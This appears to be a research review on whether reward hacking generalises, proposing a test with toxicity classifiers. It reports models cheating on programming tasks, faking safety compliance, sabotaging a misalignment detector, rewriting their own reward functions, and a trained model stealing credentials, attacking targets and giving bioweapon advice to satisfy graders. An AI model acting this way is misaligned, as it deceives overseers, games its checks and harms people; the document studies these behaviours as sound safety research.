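Some evidence suggests that different kinds of reward hacking have a common basis inside a model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that researchers add or subtract while the model writes. One way to find such a vector is to subtract the model's average activations during honest work from its average activations during cheating. Vectors derived from programming tasks also greatly reduced reward hacking on 400 natural-language examples, after some adjustment with a few samples. Steering towards hacking also made the model lie more in short stories, and steering away from it made the model lie less, though this effect was weaker.

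The natural-language examples came from *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025), a dataset of conversations in which an assistant games its task. None came from a detoxified policy, so it remains unknown whether a stock phrase learned by training against a toxicity classifier involves the same direction.

### Anthropic's experiments on wider conduct

The best evidence that reward hacking can change a model's broader behaviour comes from training on programming tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* summarises a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments, where it learned to cheat.

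The model also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. It cooperated with imagined bad actors and faked compliance with safety rules. When the researchers asked for help with code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. After further training on human feedback, the model appeared aligned in chat but remained misaligned in programming tasks.

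Training prompts that strictly warned against reward hacking led to much more misconduct, while prompts that explicitly permitted reward hacking greatly reduced it. Anthropic calls the permissive version an inoculation prompt. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with breaking rules, so the training is less likely to encourage deception and sabotage.

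If this explanation is right, toxicity training should usually have a milder effect, because a stock phrase rarely violates an explicit instruction. But if the prompt tells the policy to answer every question fully and the classifier rewards it for changing the subject, the policy learns to disregard its instructions, which is closer to Anthropic's experiment.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* closely followed Anthropic's procedure, training open models on public programming-contest problems with added loopholes. The models consistently learned to cheat, but how much this spread to other misconduct varied between models and runs.

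Anthropic's next study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), found severe misconduct of a more limited kind. Qi, Wright and colleagues trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus, on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be hackable. They wanted to approximate a real training run in which nobody had made a serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

They then placed Hacker-Opus in simulated cybersecurity tests, some based on real incidents, including an attack that Hugging Face and OpenAI had reported. In that test, Hacker-Opus stole credentials, moved through the simulated computer cluster, and tried to obtain the answer key through Hugging Face and to take control of the grader. In another test, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus confirmed that the target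 appeared real and attacked it anyway. The checkpoint from before the training never made an unauthorised attack.

Hacker-Opus also tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on building bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader. In its written reasoning during these actions, it expressed a strong desire for a high score. But it appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or where no misaligned action would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, research sabotage, or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task.

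They conclude only tentatively that reward hacking plausibly contributed to the recent incidents. The starting checkpoint is a useful baseline, but comparing it with Hacker-Opus can't separate the effect of the loopholes from the effect of additional training. A stricter control would be a model trained for just as long on the same environments with the loopholes closed.

The two studies differ on how far misconduct spreads. The 2025 model reportedly had harmful goals of its own, while Hacker-Opus seems to have pursued only the score on the task it was given. The models and training environments differed, and the 2025 model had received hints about cheating, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

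In either case, ordinary conversation can fail to reveal the problem. After real cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

Other research is less conclusive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of reward hacking and calls their combined evidence weak but consistent. In one of them, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but neither retraining against gaming nor harmlessness training eliminated it. The review cautions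 that such a sequence of environments may not arise naturally.

### Rates of reward hacking in current models

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. The reward hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios and measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without genuinely completing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which is based on TechCrunch's reporting, gives these rates:

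| Model | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

If all scenarios count equally, a model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others has a rate of 4%. A single scenario could therefore explain the gap between Astra and the two Claude models, but not the much larger gap between these three and the other two models.

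Agents tested in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) can exploit loopholes such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from information stored alongside the task, or tampering with functions that affect the evaluation. A policy that only continues a prompt cannot do any of these.

Gray Swan's rates measure reward hacking directly, so they can't be compared with toxicity scores, even though lower is better on both. A toxicity score is a proxy that a policy may exploit, and a policy that has hacked its reward with a stock phrase has a very low score.

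A closer equivalent would be the share of replies that, in human raters' judgment, get a low toxicity score by failing to answer. That share would also depend on the prompts, just as Gray Swan's rates depend on its 25 scenarios. The tracker also tests finished models, so we can't tell from its rates which part of their training led them to cheat.

### What a toxicity version would need

No published study appears to have tested whether learning to exploit a toxicity score changes a model's behavior in unrelated tasks. Li and colleagues found that truthfulness fell after preference training, but they didn't test whether reward hacking caused the decline. Taylor and colleagues come closer to such a test, because many of their fine-tuning conversations had nothing to do with computers. Their models cheated more on new tasks, and some also misbehaved in other ways. But those models learned by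 imitating examples of cheating, whereas a model trained against a toxicity score learns its exploits through reward.

A direct test could train two copies of a capable model, one against a toxicity classifier that overrates stock phrases and the other against the same classifier with that error corrected. Both copies should move the same distance from the reference model. If only the first then cheated more at programming, exploiting the error would be the likely cause, since both had received toxicity training.

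The tests should include tasks with a visible score, because Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader. It would also help to repeat the training with different instructions, telling some copies of the model to answer every question fully and allowing others to give stock replies. If Anthropic's explanation of inoculation prompts also applies to toxicity, misconduct should spread more in the copies that learned to ignore the instruction to answer fully. Researchers could also measure whether training had shifted the policy along the steering direction for reward hacking, which might reveal a change too small to affect behaviour.

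If the policy misbehaved in one trial in 1,000, we would need about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. If it never misbehaved in 300 trials, its true rate of misconduct could still be about 1%, which is higher than the rate at which Denison and colleagues' models rewrote their rewards.
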